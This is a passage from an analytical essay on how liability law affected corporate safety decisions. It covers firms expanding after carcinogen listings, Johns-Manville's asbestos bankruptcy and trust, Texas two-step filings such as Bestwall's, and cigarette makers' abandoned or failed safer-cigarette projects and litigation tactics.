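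The study identified the companies affected by a listing using a government survey of 4,490 workplaces from 1981 to 1983, which recorded the substances workers came into contact with. It counted an industry as affected if at least 7.5% of its workers had contact with the listed chemical. It then compared the 2,209 affected firms with 8,373 others in similar industries for up to ten years before and after each listing. The listings ran from 1983 to 2004 and covered 121 chemicals. Before the listings, the two groups were similar in size, debt and recent growth.

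After a listing, affected firms grew about 10% larger than the others within a few years. The growth came from firms at high risk of bankruptcy, whose assets grew 38% more and sales 48% more than those of comparable unaffected firms. Firms at low risk did not grow. Acquisitions accounted for at least 47% of the extra assets. The acquired businesses tended to be large and to generate plenty of cash, and many had no overlap with the buyer's existing business.

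Such purchases give a firm more income with which to survive future claims, but they are not investments in safety. A chemical company that buys a food business still has the same chemical in its factory and the same workers handling it. Gormley and Matsa found that sales rose by about as much as assets, which suggests that the firms were expanding their business as a whole rather than adding equipment to protect workers.

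More assets could even help the victims, since the firm could pay more of their damages. It would also have more to lose, which in theory gives it a stronger reason to take care. Ringleb and Wiggins describe the opposite, probably because managers and shareholders want different things. Managers lose their jobs if the company fails, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies and may prefer to keep it out of claimants' reach.

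The evidence mostly supports this explanation. Affected firms paid takeover premiums almost 14 percentage points higher than other buyers, and their share prices fell an average of 1.35% relative to the market around the announcements. The firms that grew were mostly those where shareholders had little power over managers. Firms whose shareholders had more power did not grow and instead increased dividends and share buybacks by about 46%. This fits the prediction of van ’t Veld and colleagues that a firm acting for its shareholders would pay out spare cash rather than leave it exposed to liability claims. Gormley and Matsa also suggest the more innocent motive that shareholders could invest the money more profitably elsewhere.

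The study did not measure safety spending or later exposure to the chemicals. Some firms may have bought a food company and also replaced the carcinogen, perhaps because the compulsory warnings alarmed their workers or because they expected regulation. The results therefore show a costly response to long-tail liability that did nothing for safety, but they do not rule out that liability also improved safety.

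### Johns-Manville's bankruptcy

Johns-Manville had much less time to plan, because its claims were already arriving. It faced 159 new asbestos lawsuits in 1976 and 792 in 1978. By 1981 it was defending about 9,300 cases brought by 12,800 people. The average award was $16,000, and the company spent another $23,400 per claim defending itself, so about 59% of the cost went on defence. A RAND Corporation study that Calhoun and Hiller cite found a similar pattern across the industry. By August 1982 companies and their insurers had spent $606m on defence, while victims had received $236m after their own legal costs.

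Johns-Manville also could not rely on its old insurance. Insurers disagreed about whether an injury happened when a worker breathed the dust or when the disease appeared, and appeals courts gave conflicting answers. Most of the insurers refused to pay, and the company sued 27 of them. In 1981 it lost its first case involving punitive damages, which insurance generally doesn't cover.

Before turning to bankruptcy, Johns-Manville had tried to use legislation to change who owed victims compensation. It was a principal drafter of two bills, introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1980, that would have paid victims standard amounts and taken away their right to sue. Both would have drawn contributions from tobacco companies and the federal government. Smoking greatly increases the risk of lung cancer for people who have breathed asbestos, and about half of the workers with intense exposure had worked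 in shipyards that the government owned or controlled. Under the 1977 bill, an asbestos company would have paid a fixed percentage of its sales from fifteen years earlier. Calhoun and Hiller note that this would have given Johns-Manville no incentive to reduce dust, because a safer factory would not have lowered its contribution. Neither bill reached the floor of Congress.

In August 1982 the company, which changed its name to Manville at about the same time, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while a court halts claims against it and supervises a plan for paying its creditors. PG&E later used it after its wildfires.

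Manville was still profitable and had $2.3bn of assets, but its solvency depended on whether one counted people who had not yet sued. Epstein, in *Manville* (1982), reported 16,500 pending claims, with 500 more arriving each month. He put the present value of all current and future claims at more than $2bn by conservative estimates, and the company's net worth before deducting them at just over $1bn. On those figures, Manville could pay its bills for the time being but not everyone it had harmed.

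Since 1978 a company had been able to file for bankruptcy without showing that it was insolvent, and its plan could include an estimate of future liabilities. Lawyers for the victims asked the court to reject Manville's petition as an abuse of bankruptcy. The judge refused, reasoning that the company should not have to wait until it was beyond rescue.

The court accepted a plan in December 1986, and the company left bankruptcy in 1988. A new trust would pay the victims, who could no longer sue the company. The plan gave the trust $615m of insurance money, $200m in cash, $1.8bn in bonds, a fifth of profits after four years and between 50% and 80% of the company's shares. The new shares diluted the value of existing shareholders' stock by 94%.

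### What the victims received

The Manville trust for asbestos victims ran out of cash in July 1990, less than two years after it opened, with about 150,000 claims pending. Manville agreed to add up to $520m over seven years, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Manville Trust for Asbestos Victims to Get Cash Infusion* (1990).

The planners had expected no more than 100,000 claims over three decades. By 1994 the trust had paid 30,000 people more than $1bn and received another 200,000 claims, worth $5bn to $6bn, according to the newspaper's later report, *Trust Proposes Settling Asbestos Claims at 10% of Value* (1994). The people already paid had received over $33,000 on average. At the proposed 10% of value, the remaining claimants would receive an average of $2,500 to $3,000.

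The trust did adopt the 10% rate, then cut it to 5% in June 2001 because claims had increased further. By September 2005 the trust had received more than 690,000 claims and paid out $3.4bn, according to Lederer's (2005) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The rate later rose to 7.5%, or $26,250 on a mesothelioma claim that the trust valued at $350,000, according to a table from a 2013 hearing of the Pennsylvania General Assembly. *Limited Liability: Playing It Safe or Going Big?* (Hou, 2023) reports that the rate was 5.1% by 2019, which would reduce the payment on the same claim to $17,850.

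These percentages apply to the values the trust assigned, which may differ from what a jury would have awarded, but they roughly show how much of the harm a large company can leave unpaid. Manville's payment rates were not unusually low. The eight asbestos trusts in the Pennsylvania table paid between 7.5% and 35%. Congress wrote arrangements like Manville's into the bankruptcy code as section 524(g), and the GAO, its audit office, counted 60 asbestos trusts founded since 1988.

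### Did Manville escape?

Calhoun and Hiller defended Manville's bankruptcy as a reasonable way to balance present and future victims. If Manville had kept paying in full, or if creditors had broken it up, the money would have gone to the people who fell ill first. Someone whose mesothelioma appeared in 2000 would have had no company to sue. A surviving business could keep earning money for later victims. Its shareholders had paid heavily, and Calhoun and Hiller doubted that destroying the company would punish the right people, because the senior figures behind the original concealment were all dead.

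The journalist Paul Brodeur, who covered the lawsuits from the point of view of the victims' lawyers, thought the company was using legal complexities to avoid responsibility. He believed the litigation had succeeded and the bankruptcy court was undoing that success. The bankruptcy filing stopped every lawsuit just as juries were beginning to award punitive damages, and victims then waited about six years for the trust to open.

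Calhoun and Hiller have the better argument about compensation, though they were writing before the trust ran out of money. Its early claimants did far better than its later ones, which is the unfairness the plan was supposed to prevent. But it still had $1.7bn left in 2005, and a plan based on a more realistic forecast could have paid everyone at a similar rate from the start. Brodeur's complaint is stronger on deterrence. Calhoun and Hiller conceded that the settlement sacrificed punishment and incentives for prevention to compensate victims. They wrote that nothing in the litigation suggested it would be a mistake, in purely economic terms, for managers in a similar position to hide the problem for as long as possible and then fight every lawsuit.

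Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that liability could have deterred little before the 1960s, because the companies faced no discernible risk of lawsuits from users of their products. In his view, *Borel* therefore punished them under a rule they could not have known about. Insurers' behaviour in the 1940s supports him. They considered product liability so minor that they did not price it separately, and they often provided the cover free to win other business.

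Johns-Manville settled employees' lawsuits in 1933 and tried to prevent more, so Epstein goes too far in saying that the companies could have had no inkling of the danger. But he is probably right that its managers did not expect anything like the eventual bill. Even discounted for the delay, that bill would have been large. At a discount rate of 8%, a $1bn loss in 1982 was equivalent to a loss of about $27m in 1935, roughly two-thirds of the company's annual sales a decade earlier. A manager who was sure of that loss would have had good reason to spend millions on preventing it, but one who put the chance at 1% would have spent at most $270,000.

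### Leaving the liabilities in a new subsidiary

Manville put the whole company into bankruptcy, and its shareholders bore much of the loss. A more recent method, called the Texas two-step, is meant to avoid this. Texas law allows a company to divide itself in two and choose which part receives the liabilities. The company first assigns its asbestos liabilities to a new affiliate. The affiliate then files under Chapter 11, while the main business stays out of bankruptcy.

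Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, was the first to try this, in 2017, with a subsidiary called Bestwall. Asbestos claimants object that Bestwall filed for bankruptcy despite having billions of dollars available for dividends to shareholders, as Mealey's reported in *Supreme Court Declines To Review Georgia-Pacific Spinoff’s Bankruptcy Case* (2026). Bestwall replies that Congress specifically authorized companies to resolve asbestos claims through bankruptcy in section 524(g).

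The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for North Carolina and four other states, has allowed these cases to continue. In August 2025 it refused, by two votes to one, to dismiss Bestwall's, holding that bankruptcy courts have jurisdiction over solvent debtors, including those created by a two-step, according to Chapter11Cases' *Fourth Circuit Rules Bankruptcy Courts Have Jurisdiction Over Solvent Debtors*. In February 2026 another divided panel ruled that such a filing is not automatically in bad faith. Judge King wrote in a long dissent that the method subverted the bankruptcy code to evade liability, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026).

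Bestwall's claimants then appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined on June 1, 2026 to hear the case (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy*, 2026). That left the Fourth Circuit's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, has been stricter, so where a company can file matters a great deal. The court ordered the dismissal of a similar case, which a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary had filed over talc claims, because the subsidiary was not in financial distress (*In re LTL Management*, 2023).

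Calhoun and Hiller's defence of Manville applies less well to a two-step. A two-step may also end in a trust that treats present and future victims alike, but the parent's shareholders need not give up most of their shares, and the main business never comes under the bankruptcy court's control. How much money the victims lose depends on what the parent eventually contributes, but they have already lost time. Bestwall's case was almost nine years old when the Supreme Court turned the claimants away, and mesothelioma usually kills soon after it appears.

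Georgia-Pacific could not have based its safety spending decades ago on a method nobody used until 2017, but a company deciding today how much to spend on a long-tail hazard can take the method into account and expect to pay later and possibly less. A bipartisan group of senators wants to prevent this. Their bill, which Mondaq describes in *US Supreme Court Asked to Review Bestwall's Texas Two-Step*, would require courts to presume bad faith when a company files for bankruptcy after dividing itself this way, and would stop them from shielding its solvent parent from lawsuits in the meantime.

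## Cigarette makers and the search for a less harmful cigarette

In 1953 the American researcher Ernest Wynder and two colleagues reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused tumours. Smokers with lung cancer began suing cigarette makers in the same decade. A company that made a less harmful cigarette would have had a strong selling point and, under the standard theory of liability, less to pay in future damages. Several companies tried to make one, but their lawyers warned that success might increase what they owed to people who had smoked the old brands.

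### How a safer cigarette could raise liability

In court, the companies argued that nobody could make a less dangerous cigarette, and that smokers knew as much about the danger as the companies did. A safer cigarette would weaken both defences. If a company could sell one in 1988, a jury might ask why it had not done so in 1978. The laboratory tests behind the new design would also show that the company knew which parts of the smoke caused tumours when its customers did not.

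Suppose existing smokers could bring $20bn of claims against a company and future smokers another $20bn, but the company wins so often that it expects to pay only 1% of each, or $200m. A cigarette that halves the harm to future smokers saves the company $100m. If the same cigarette raises the chance of paying the existing claims from 1% to 5%, it costs the company $800m. Winning in court therefore makes a safer design less attractive, because the company can save little on future claims and could lose much more on existing ones.

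Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars plaintiffs from using later repairs as proof of fault, did little to solve this problem. Plaintiffs can still use a repair to prove that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes it, and cigarette makers had disputed it for years. Givelber found that lawyers for R.J. Reynolds thought the rule gave the company virtually no protection. To benefit from it, Reynolds would have had to concede that a less dangerous cigarette was possible. The law also gave no special protection to the research that came before a new design.

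Mueller and Kirkpatrick, whose evidence textbook Givelber quotes, doubt that large manufacturers need such a rule. Like the owner of Givelber's dark staircase, a company that corrects a defect early in a production run has more to gain from preventing future claims than to lose on past ones. This reasoning applies better to a heater with a faulty valve than to a cigarette. Lung cancer usually follows decades of smoking, so most of the people who would fall ill over the next twenty years had already smoked the old brands for a long time. A safer cigarette would have come late in the production run, when the company had the most past customers who might sue.

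Research was risky for a manufacturer even if it never led to a new product. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that the rules on causation reward companies for not testing what they sell. A victim has to prove that the product caused the disease, which takes long-term studies that plaintiffs and government programmes are unlikely to carry out. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore generally avoid liability, while one that does may produce the best evidence against itself. Wagner proposed that courts presume an inadequately tested product caused the plaintiff's illness unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. Companies that tested thoroughly and found their products safe would be immune from suit, and all companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

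Wagner's argument only partly fits cigarettes. Independent scientists studied smoking, and Givelber notes that smokers usually had enough evidence of causation to get their cases to a jury. Smokers lost mainly because jurors thought they should have quit. But outsiders could not easily find out what a company knew about its own smoke, or whether it could have changed the design, so a company still gained by not investigating.

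### Lawyers and the laboratories

In 1954 the cigarette companies publicly promised to support research into smoking and health. Their scientists kept studying smoke, filters and tobacco blends, but lawyers gained a lot of influence over whether the companies investigated disease.

In 1961 the president of Philip Morris asked for a defensive strategy on health, and a company scientist replied with eleven proposals. They included changing the temperature at which tobacco burned, looking for tobacco substitutes, and stockpiling materials so the company could quickly remove a component of smoke if researchers showed it caused cancer. He also suggested moving into other businesses, which the stronger cigarette companies later did, much like the firms in Gormley and Matsa's study. He did not suggest that Philip Morris find out for itself whether smoking caused cancer.

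A 1966 American Tobacco memorandum explains the legal reasoning. At a meeting with the company's scientists, a lawyer named Miss Brown gave the example of Wynder's mouse experiments. The company had criticized the conclusions people drew from such experiments, so she argued that if it now repeated the experiments, a jury or Congress would take this as an admission that they meant something. She also feared that any research one company could afford would look paltry beside the scale of cancer and heart disease, so doing some research could look worse than doing none. She left the choice of experiments to the company but asked it to tell the lawyers about any that might cause these problems.

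At least one senior scientist thought the lawsuits had blocked useful work. Helmut Wakeham of Philip Morris wrote that the industry's experts had not been allowed to contribute "because of the liability suit situation". In a later deposition, lawyers asked him about a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do biological research in their own laboratories. If the agreement existed, Reynolds broke it by experimenting on animals from 1965 to 1970 in a laboratory that its staff called the mouse house.

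People who knew the mouse house disagreed about why Reynolds closed it. One of its scientists said the company did not want to collect information that might be used against it. Company officials said the industry-funded Council for Tobacco Research could do the work more efficiently. A toxicologist hired by Reynolds's defence lawyers in 1985 blamed poor management and excessive spending. The laboratory had also lost some of its purpose when Reynolds had to sell two food businesses that relied on it.

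The evidence from Liggett & Myers, which made Chesterfield, is more direct. The Committee on Government Reform and Oversight Minority Staff's *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997) analyses confidential memoranda by the company's lawyers. In 1971 Liggett's general counsel recommended paying for a university study of cancer partly because it had nothing to do with smoking, so he could not see how it might "ricochet to our detriment". In 1963, before he became general counsel, he had objected to a letter telling doctors about the filter on Liggett's Lark brand, which captured gases that interfere with the lungs' ability to clear themselves. He objected because the letter relied on animal experiments, and Liggett had always argued in court that such results did not necessarily apply to people. Legal advice affected what Liggett said about this safety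 feature, but the company still developed and used it.

In its racketeering case against the industry, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended which research projects to approve and that six companies followed their recommendations. Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 opinion in the case (reproduced by vLex) has a section on how executives and lawyers directed the companies' joint research. She wrote that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in the industry's fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

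### Liggett's palladium cigarette

Liggett began working with the research company Arthur D. Little in 1954 to find out which substances in smoke caused the tumours in Wynder's experiments and whether it could remove those substances. The main cause was polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, compounds that form when tobacco burns. The researchers tested several hundred additives by burning them with tobacco. Palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, reduced the harmful compounds the most, and adding nitrate reduced them further.

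When researchers painted tar on the skin of mice, tar from tobacco treated with both additives produced up to 88% fewer benign tumours and up to 100% fewer cancers than ordinary tar. The extra nitrate increased the irritant gases in the smoke, so Liggett developed a filter to remove them. An undated memorandum, which the minority staff attribute to Liggett's lawyers, predicted "major health benefits". But the mouse tests could not show what would happen to people who inhaled the smoke for thirty years, or whether the cigarette would reduce heart disease.

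Liggett had spent $13m on this programme of biological tests by the end of 1978, an average of about $500,000 a year. Givelber puts the figure at $15m. The cigarette, known as Project XA, was close to going on sale. The page *Project XA* on SourceWatch, an online reference work, describes Liggett as stockpiling palladium for production, and another page there reports that the company believed its cigarettes were of commercial quality. Liggett dropped the project in 1978 or 1979.

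In October 1977 Liggett's general counsel, Joseph Greer, drafted a memorandum warning that an advertisement that stated or implied a health benefit might set off cancer lawsuits and "result in infinite liability". In two recent cases, Liggett had argued that skin-painting tests on mice were scientifically invalid. Using such a test to show that palladium prevented 80% of tumours would destroy that defence. The research would also suggest that Liggett knew more about cancer than before, so a court might require stronger warnings on its existing brands or find it negligent for not giving them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, would demand proof of any health claim, and plaintiffs could then use that proof.

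This is strong evidence that fear of liability worked against a safer product, because Greer wrote before Liggett decided and described the lawsuits he was worried about. The minority staff infer that his advice prevailed. James Mold, a former assistant director of research, also testified that Liggett abandoned XA because of litigation fears, according to SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*. Another executive wrote that "any domestic activity" would increase the risk of cancer lawsuits over existing products. The word "domestic" suggests he was thinking of American courts in particular.

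Greer's memorandum concerned a cigarette advertised with health claims. Liggett could have sold XA without those claims, but smokers would then have had little reason to choose it, and Liggett would have had little hope of recovering its costs.

There may also have been practical obstacles. Reynolds had tried putting palladium in a filter and dropped the idea, partly because it thought commercial production would use up the world's supply within a year. Mold said supply would not have been a problem. Reynolds's outside lawyers noted that the two companies' accounts contradicted each other, and thought the car industry's use of palladium seemed to support Mold. A small company such as Liggett would in any case have needed less palladium than Reynolds. By 2005 another company was selling a palladium cigarette called Omni.

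### The alleged threat from other companies

Mold said that pressure from other cigarette makers was the second reason Liggett dropped XA. The Justice Department alleged that Brown & Williamson, a larger rival, had threatened Liggett's "very existence" and had threatened to exclude it from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, and from the companies' joint legal defence (SourceWatch).

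Brown & Williamson would have had a plausible motive, because XA would have made every company that sold ordinary cigarettes more likely to have to pay claims, while only Liggett would have earned the profits from it. Liggett also depended on its rivals' help in court.

The evidence for the threat is second-hand. Meyer, a former Liggett lawyer, testified for Washington State in its lawsuit against the industry. He said that Greer, who died in 1985, had told him about a warning from a Brown & Williamson lawyer. Meyer said that the industry had threatened Liggett, but he sometimes seemed unsure when he used the word "threat", according to *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, a newspaper report reposted by the Media Awareness Project. SourceWatch also describes an apparent threat of retaliation from Philip Morris, so it is unclear whether one company or several pressured Liggett.

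Courts have not confirmed that the industry suppressed safer cigarettes. In the 1988 trial over the death of Rose Cipollone, Judge Lee Sarokin let the jury consider whether three companies, including Liggett, had conspired to hide the dangers of smoking. But he dismissed the claim that they had caused her cancer by not marketing a safer cigarette, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms’ Trial to Continue*. The law review article *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* explains that her husband had failed to show a close enough causal link between the companies' decision not to market one and her illness.

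The Justice Department's claim got further, because Kessler refused the companies' request to reject it without a trial (U.S. District Court, District of Columbia's *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2004)). After a nine-month trial, she found that the companies had committed fraud, suppressed research and destroyed documents. But she found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, and she did not hold Liggett liable. The companies denied ever committing fraud, and Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported her ruling (Los Angeles Times).

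An industry-wide plan to suppress safer cigarettes therefore remains an allegation. Greer's memorandum does show that Liggett's lawyers opposed XA, and Kessler's finding is consistent with that.

The Cipollone decision also suggests that Greer exaggerated the danger. The plaintiff tried to use Liggett's failure to sell a safer cigarette against it, but the claim never reached the jury. This was not a full test of Greer's prediction, because XA might have been much better evidence if it had gone on sale and sold well. But Givelber points out that lawyers have little to gain from playing down a legal risk, and that they tend to treat the worst case as the expected one when they advise on a new plan. Liggett's decision would have depended on what its managers believed the company might have to pay, even if they were wrong.

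### Reynolds and Premier

Reynolds was willing to take the risk that Liggett avoided. Around 1970 it had considered a device that delivered nicotine in an aerosol, but consumers disliked the taste and the idea. Around 1980 it returned to cigarettes that did not burn tobacco. Gerald Long, later its chief executive, proposed in a 1981 memorandum a product that would look and taste like a cigarette and that government bodies might declare clinically safe. He hoped it would keep worried smokers and win back people who had quit. In 1984 he told staff that the project was one of the most important of their careers. Philip Morris started its own work on "non-burning pleasure articles" that year, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Industry Project List appendix* (2015).

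The result was Premier, a cigarette with a heating element at the tip that the smoker lit to warm the tobacco without burning it. Reynolds compared the process to hot water passing through coffee grounds. The smoke was mostly water and glycerol, with nicotine, and contained far fewer of the carcinogens that burning produces. Liggett had tried to remove one group of compounds from the smoke, whereas Reynolds tried to keep most of the carcinogens from forming. Reynolds explained its reasoning in a 2000 document quoted in *IQOS*, an article on a later Philip Morris product. No one could say which substances in smoke caused the cancer risk, so the best strategy was to reduce them all.

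Givelber, who reconstructed the project from company documents, does not give its total cost. The project lasted about eight years, and Long expected part of the production to need completely new equipment. It was clearly a safety investment, although Reynolds expected to profit from it.

Lawyers were closely involved in Premier from development to marketing. Reynolds had stopped experimenting on animals more than a decade earlier, but it now had to test whether Premier's smoke caused cancer, which it euphemistically called "biological activity." The lawyers worried that plaintiffs would ask why the company had resumed the experiments. They also studied in detail whether routine requests for documents in other lawsuits would force Reynolds to hand over the Premier research.

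Reynolds prepared arguments for both Premier's success and its failure. If Premier sold well, Reynolds would say that it could not have developed the cigarette earlier, and that Premier was meant to reassure worried smokers, not to protect their health. If Premier failed, Reynolds could cite it as proof that no one could sell a cigarette that didn't burn tobacco.

The lawyers also controlled what the company could say. In June 1980 a Reynolds lawyer, Samuel Witt, told marketing staff that they could not offer smokers a solution to their health worries because of "two words: product liability". He congratulated them on having no documents about a "safer" cigarette, a hint that they should make sure they had none. In 1988 another company lawyer told the Premier sales force that they could talk about a "cleaner" smoke but should resist customers who wanted to hear that Premier was safe. One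 employee wondered why the company was working so hard to make the cigarette safe if it was not going to sell it as safe.

Premier went on sale in test markets in late 1988. Smokers found it hard to draw on and disliked the taste. Three months later shipments were 95% below the original forecast, and Reynolds withdrew Premier at the end of February 1989.

The ban on health claims probably hurt sales, since it kept Reynolds from telling smokers the main reason to put up with the taste, but the history of Eclipse, Premier's successor, suggests that the ban wasn't the main problem. Reynolds decided it had to emphasize the potential health benefits to get smokers to try Eclipse, and did so in advertisements from 2000, according to a Vermont court decision published by the California Attorney General. Eclipse still failed commercially, according to *Heated tobacco products*, an article on the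 industry's later devices. It may not have been much safer either. *Lung Deposition Analyses of Inhaled Toxic Aerosols*, a scientific review, notes that researchers still detected several strong carcinogens in its smoke.

Premier shows that fear of lawsuits did not always stop a cigarette company from investing in a safer product. Reynolds understood the legal danger as well as Liggett did. It went ahead because it thought the potential market was large enough, and it relied on its lawyers to limit the damage.

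### Companies in Britain and Australia

Givelber finds that cigarette companies in Britain and Australia, where there were fewer lawsuits, behaved in many of the same ways as companies in the United States. This is evidence against the idea that American liability explains why the companies avoided health research and denied that smoking caused disease. In Britain, a smoker who sued a cigarette company and lost had to pay the company's legal costs. Yet in 1978 British American Tobacco (BAT) was still insisting that statistics alone could not prove that smoking caused disease. The head of Imperial Tobacco, another British manufacturer, testified in 2003 that he did not know whether cigarettes caused cancer.

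BAT is a poor comparison, however, because it owned the American company Brown & Williamson, and anything it admitted in Britain could help plaintiffs in the United States. In May 1980 a secret BAT paper proposed acknowledging that smoking was probably harmful to a small percentage of heavy smokers. The paper attributed the company's apparent lack of credibility to "the severe constraint of the American legal position". Within a year, Reynolds's chief scientist had met BAT's research director to argue against any change, and BAT kept to the industry's position. The BAT paper contradicts the 1997 testimony of Walker Merryman, a Tobacco Institute spokesman, that the American companies had denied causation because of scientific controversy and not for legal reasons.

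Sellers outside the United States were less cautious. In his 1980 talk, Witt complained that the head of France's tobacco monopoly had said it acknowledged in its advertisements that tobacco was toxic. In Brazil, advertisers were calling low-tar smoking an intelligent decision, and a leading brand in Hong Kong was known in Chinese as "the health brand". These examples suggest that American liability restricted health claims, but they reveal little about research, because a company can make health claims without making a safer cigarette.

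BAT also continued basic research on smoking after 1966, when American Tobacco's lawyers were arguing against such work. BAT may have done so because it had less to fear from lawsuits at home. A better test would compare the research spending of American companies with that of manufacturers that sold nothing in the United States.

### Other reasons for the companies' choices

Givelber concludes that nobody can say exactly how much of the companies' behaviour came from fear of lawsuits. He thinks this fear helped give lawyers control over research and advertising, but that the companies had good reasons to act as they did even without it. One was the risk of regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reynolds's lawyers warned marketing staff that health claims could bring a cigarette under the FDA's authority, and that this had happened to other companies' brands at least three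 times. The agency could then demand proof of safety and seize products. The concern was reasonable, since the American Medical Association later campaigned for the FDA to regulate Premier as a drug delivery device.

Marketing was another reason. Calling one cigarette safer would suggest that the company's other brands were harmful, which might lead some smokers to quit.

The third reason was that burning tobacco produces carcinogens whatever the blend, and by the 1970s the companies had good grounds to doubt that they could make a burning cigarette safe. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) give liability somewhat more weight. They attribute the decline of safer-cigarette projects in the 1980s to both technical failures and lawyers' worries about liability for older brands.

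The lawyers' caution may even have saved lives. Low-tar cigarettes were no healthier, because smokers inhaled them more deeply, but many people believed they were. On legal advice, American companies did not say outright that these cigarettes were safer. That claim would have been false and would probably have persuaded some people not to quit. Givelber guesses that liability improved public health overall by holding back supposedly safe cigarettes. If he is right, liability discouraged some safety investment without making smokers less safe.

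A weakness of the physical explanation is that the companies were confident no safer cigarette was possible partly because they had chosen not to do research that might have shown otherwise. Liggett, for example, had a design that greatly reduced tumours in mice, but dropped it before anyone could learn whether it helped smokers.

The industry was reluctant to make self-extinguishing cigarettes, which are less likely to start fires, and the chemistry of smoke cannot explain this reluctance either. In 1988 Reynolds estimated that changing all its brands would require new facilities costing $200m to $300m. That expense alone might have been enough to delay the change, but a 1983 BAT document recorded that the Tobacco Institute had decided not to work actively on self-extinguishing cigarettes "for product liability reasons".

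## How cigarette makers kept lawsuits cheap, and what the settlements changed

In March 1954 Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis. Smokers and their families filed hundreds more suits over the next four decades, and none collected damages. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) cites estimates of the total from about 275 suits to 813.

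Cigarette makers faced enormous potential liability. By the mid-1950s lung cancer was killing more than 25,000 Americans a year, and studies attributed well over half of the lung cancer deaths among men to cigarettes. Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, contrasted the cigarette makers' perfect record in court with the bankruptcies that lawsuits had caused at Manville and at A.H. Robins, which made a harmful contraceptive device.

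### Refusing to settle

The cigarette companies decided never to settle smokers' lawsuits, whereas Johns-Manville had settled its first asbestos cases cheaply in 1933. In 1980 a lawyer advising Reynolds explained that if the industry lost or settled a single case, thousands of other smokers might file claims, and even small payments to all of them would be "prohibitive".

The policy makes sense only across many cases. Suppose a company can settle a claim for $100,000 or spend $2m fighting it. Settling is cheaper if nobody else sues, but if the payment attracts 1,000 more claims, settling those at the same price costs another $100m.

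*A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes how the companies also tried to make suing them as expensive as possible. *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct* (Guardino and Daynard) quotes a 1982 Brown & Williamson training manual on how to investigate a smoker. Investigators first searched court, property and voter records and drew up a family tree with causes of death. Before approaching the family, they interviewed old school friends and former co-workers, whom the smoker's lawyer was less likely to have warned. Lawyers questioned Rose Cipollone for four days and asked her, among other things, whether she bit her nails.

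The companies resisted similar questions about themselves. They also got court orders that barred smokers' lawyers from sharing the documents they received, so each lawyer had to start from the beginning. Most of these lawyers worked alone and earned a fee only if they won. In 1988 a lawyer for Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that the company had won a group of cases "by making that other son of a bitch spend all his" money.

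### *Pritchard*, *Green* and *Cipollone*

Otto Pritchard sued Liggett in October 1954. His case lasted more than ten years and went through two trials and two appeals. The second jury agreed that smoking had caused his cancer but found that he had accepted the risk. An appeals court ordered a third trial, and Pritchard gave up before it began.

Edwin Green's family came closer to winning. In 1960 a Florida jury found that Lucky Strike cigarettes had caused his fatal lung cancer, but that American Tobacco, which made them, could not have known of the danger in time. Florida's supreme court then ruled that the company's ignorance was no defence to a claim that it had sold an unfit product. But the jury at a second trial sided with the company, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1969. Four years later the same court ruled against asbestos manufacturers in *Borel*.

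*Cipollone* was the first case in which a jury awarded damages. Rose Cipollone sued three companies in 1983 and died the following year. After a four-month trial in 1988, the jury rejected the conspiracy and fraud claims but awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken an express promise that its cigarettes were safe. It also found that Liggett should have given better warnings before 1966, but held Cipollone 80% responsible for her own illness, which barred that claim. An appeals court overturned the award in 1990 and ordered a new trial. The family dropped the case in November 1992 because its lawyers would no longer pay for it.

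According to Lehman and Phelps, in a legal encyclopedia, the family's three law firms had spent more than $6.2m and the defendants $40m, 100 times the award. Engstrom and Rabin give a much lower figure for the family's side, over $500,000, which still exceeds the award even though it leaves out the lawyers' time. In another New Jersey case, *Haines*, the smoker's law firm asked to withdraw after its costs passed $5m.

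The $40m was probably a good investment for the companies. If 10,000 families a year had each won $400,000, the industry would have owed $4bn a year. The spending kept the chance of having to pay for harm (q in the first section's formula) close to zero. Liability therefore made cigarette companies spend heavily on legal defence, which did not make cigarettes safer. By the mid-1990s, their legal fees exceeded $600m a year.

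### What smokers were supposed to know

Cigarette makers argued that smokers had known the risk, but also denied that anyone had proved that smoking caused cancer. The two positions were hard to reconcile, but the first argument persuaded many jurors.

Product liability law also helped cigarette makers. In 1965 the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, judges and scholars, published section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow. The section made sellers strictly liable for defective products that were unreasonably dangerous, and the court in *Borel* relied on it. But under its official comment i, "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful, though tobacco with a dangerous contaminant might be.

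The comment rested on the idea that a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer expects. Under that test, a manufacturer becomes safer from claims as the hazard becomes better known. Givelber put the word "decided" in quotation marks when describing the institute's conclusion that a product was not defective merely because it was lethal. Such comments do not bind courts, but this one gave the companies a respectable authority to cite.

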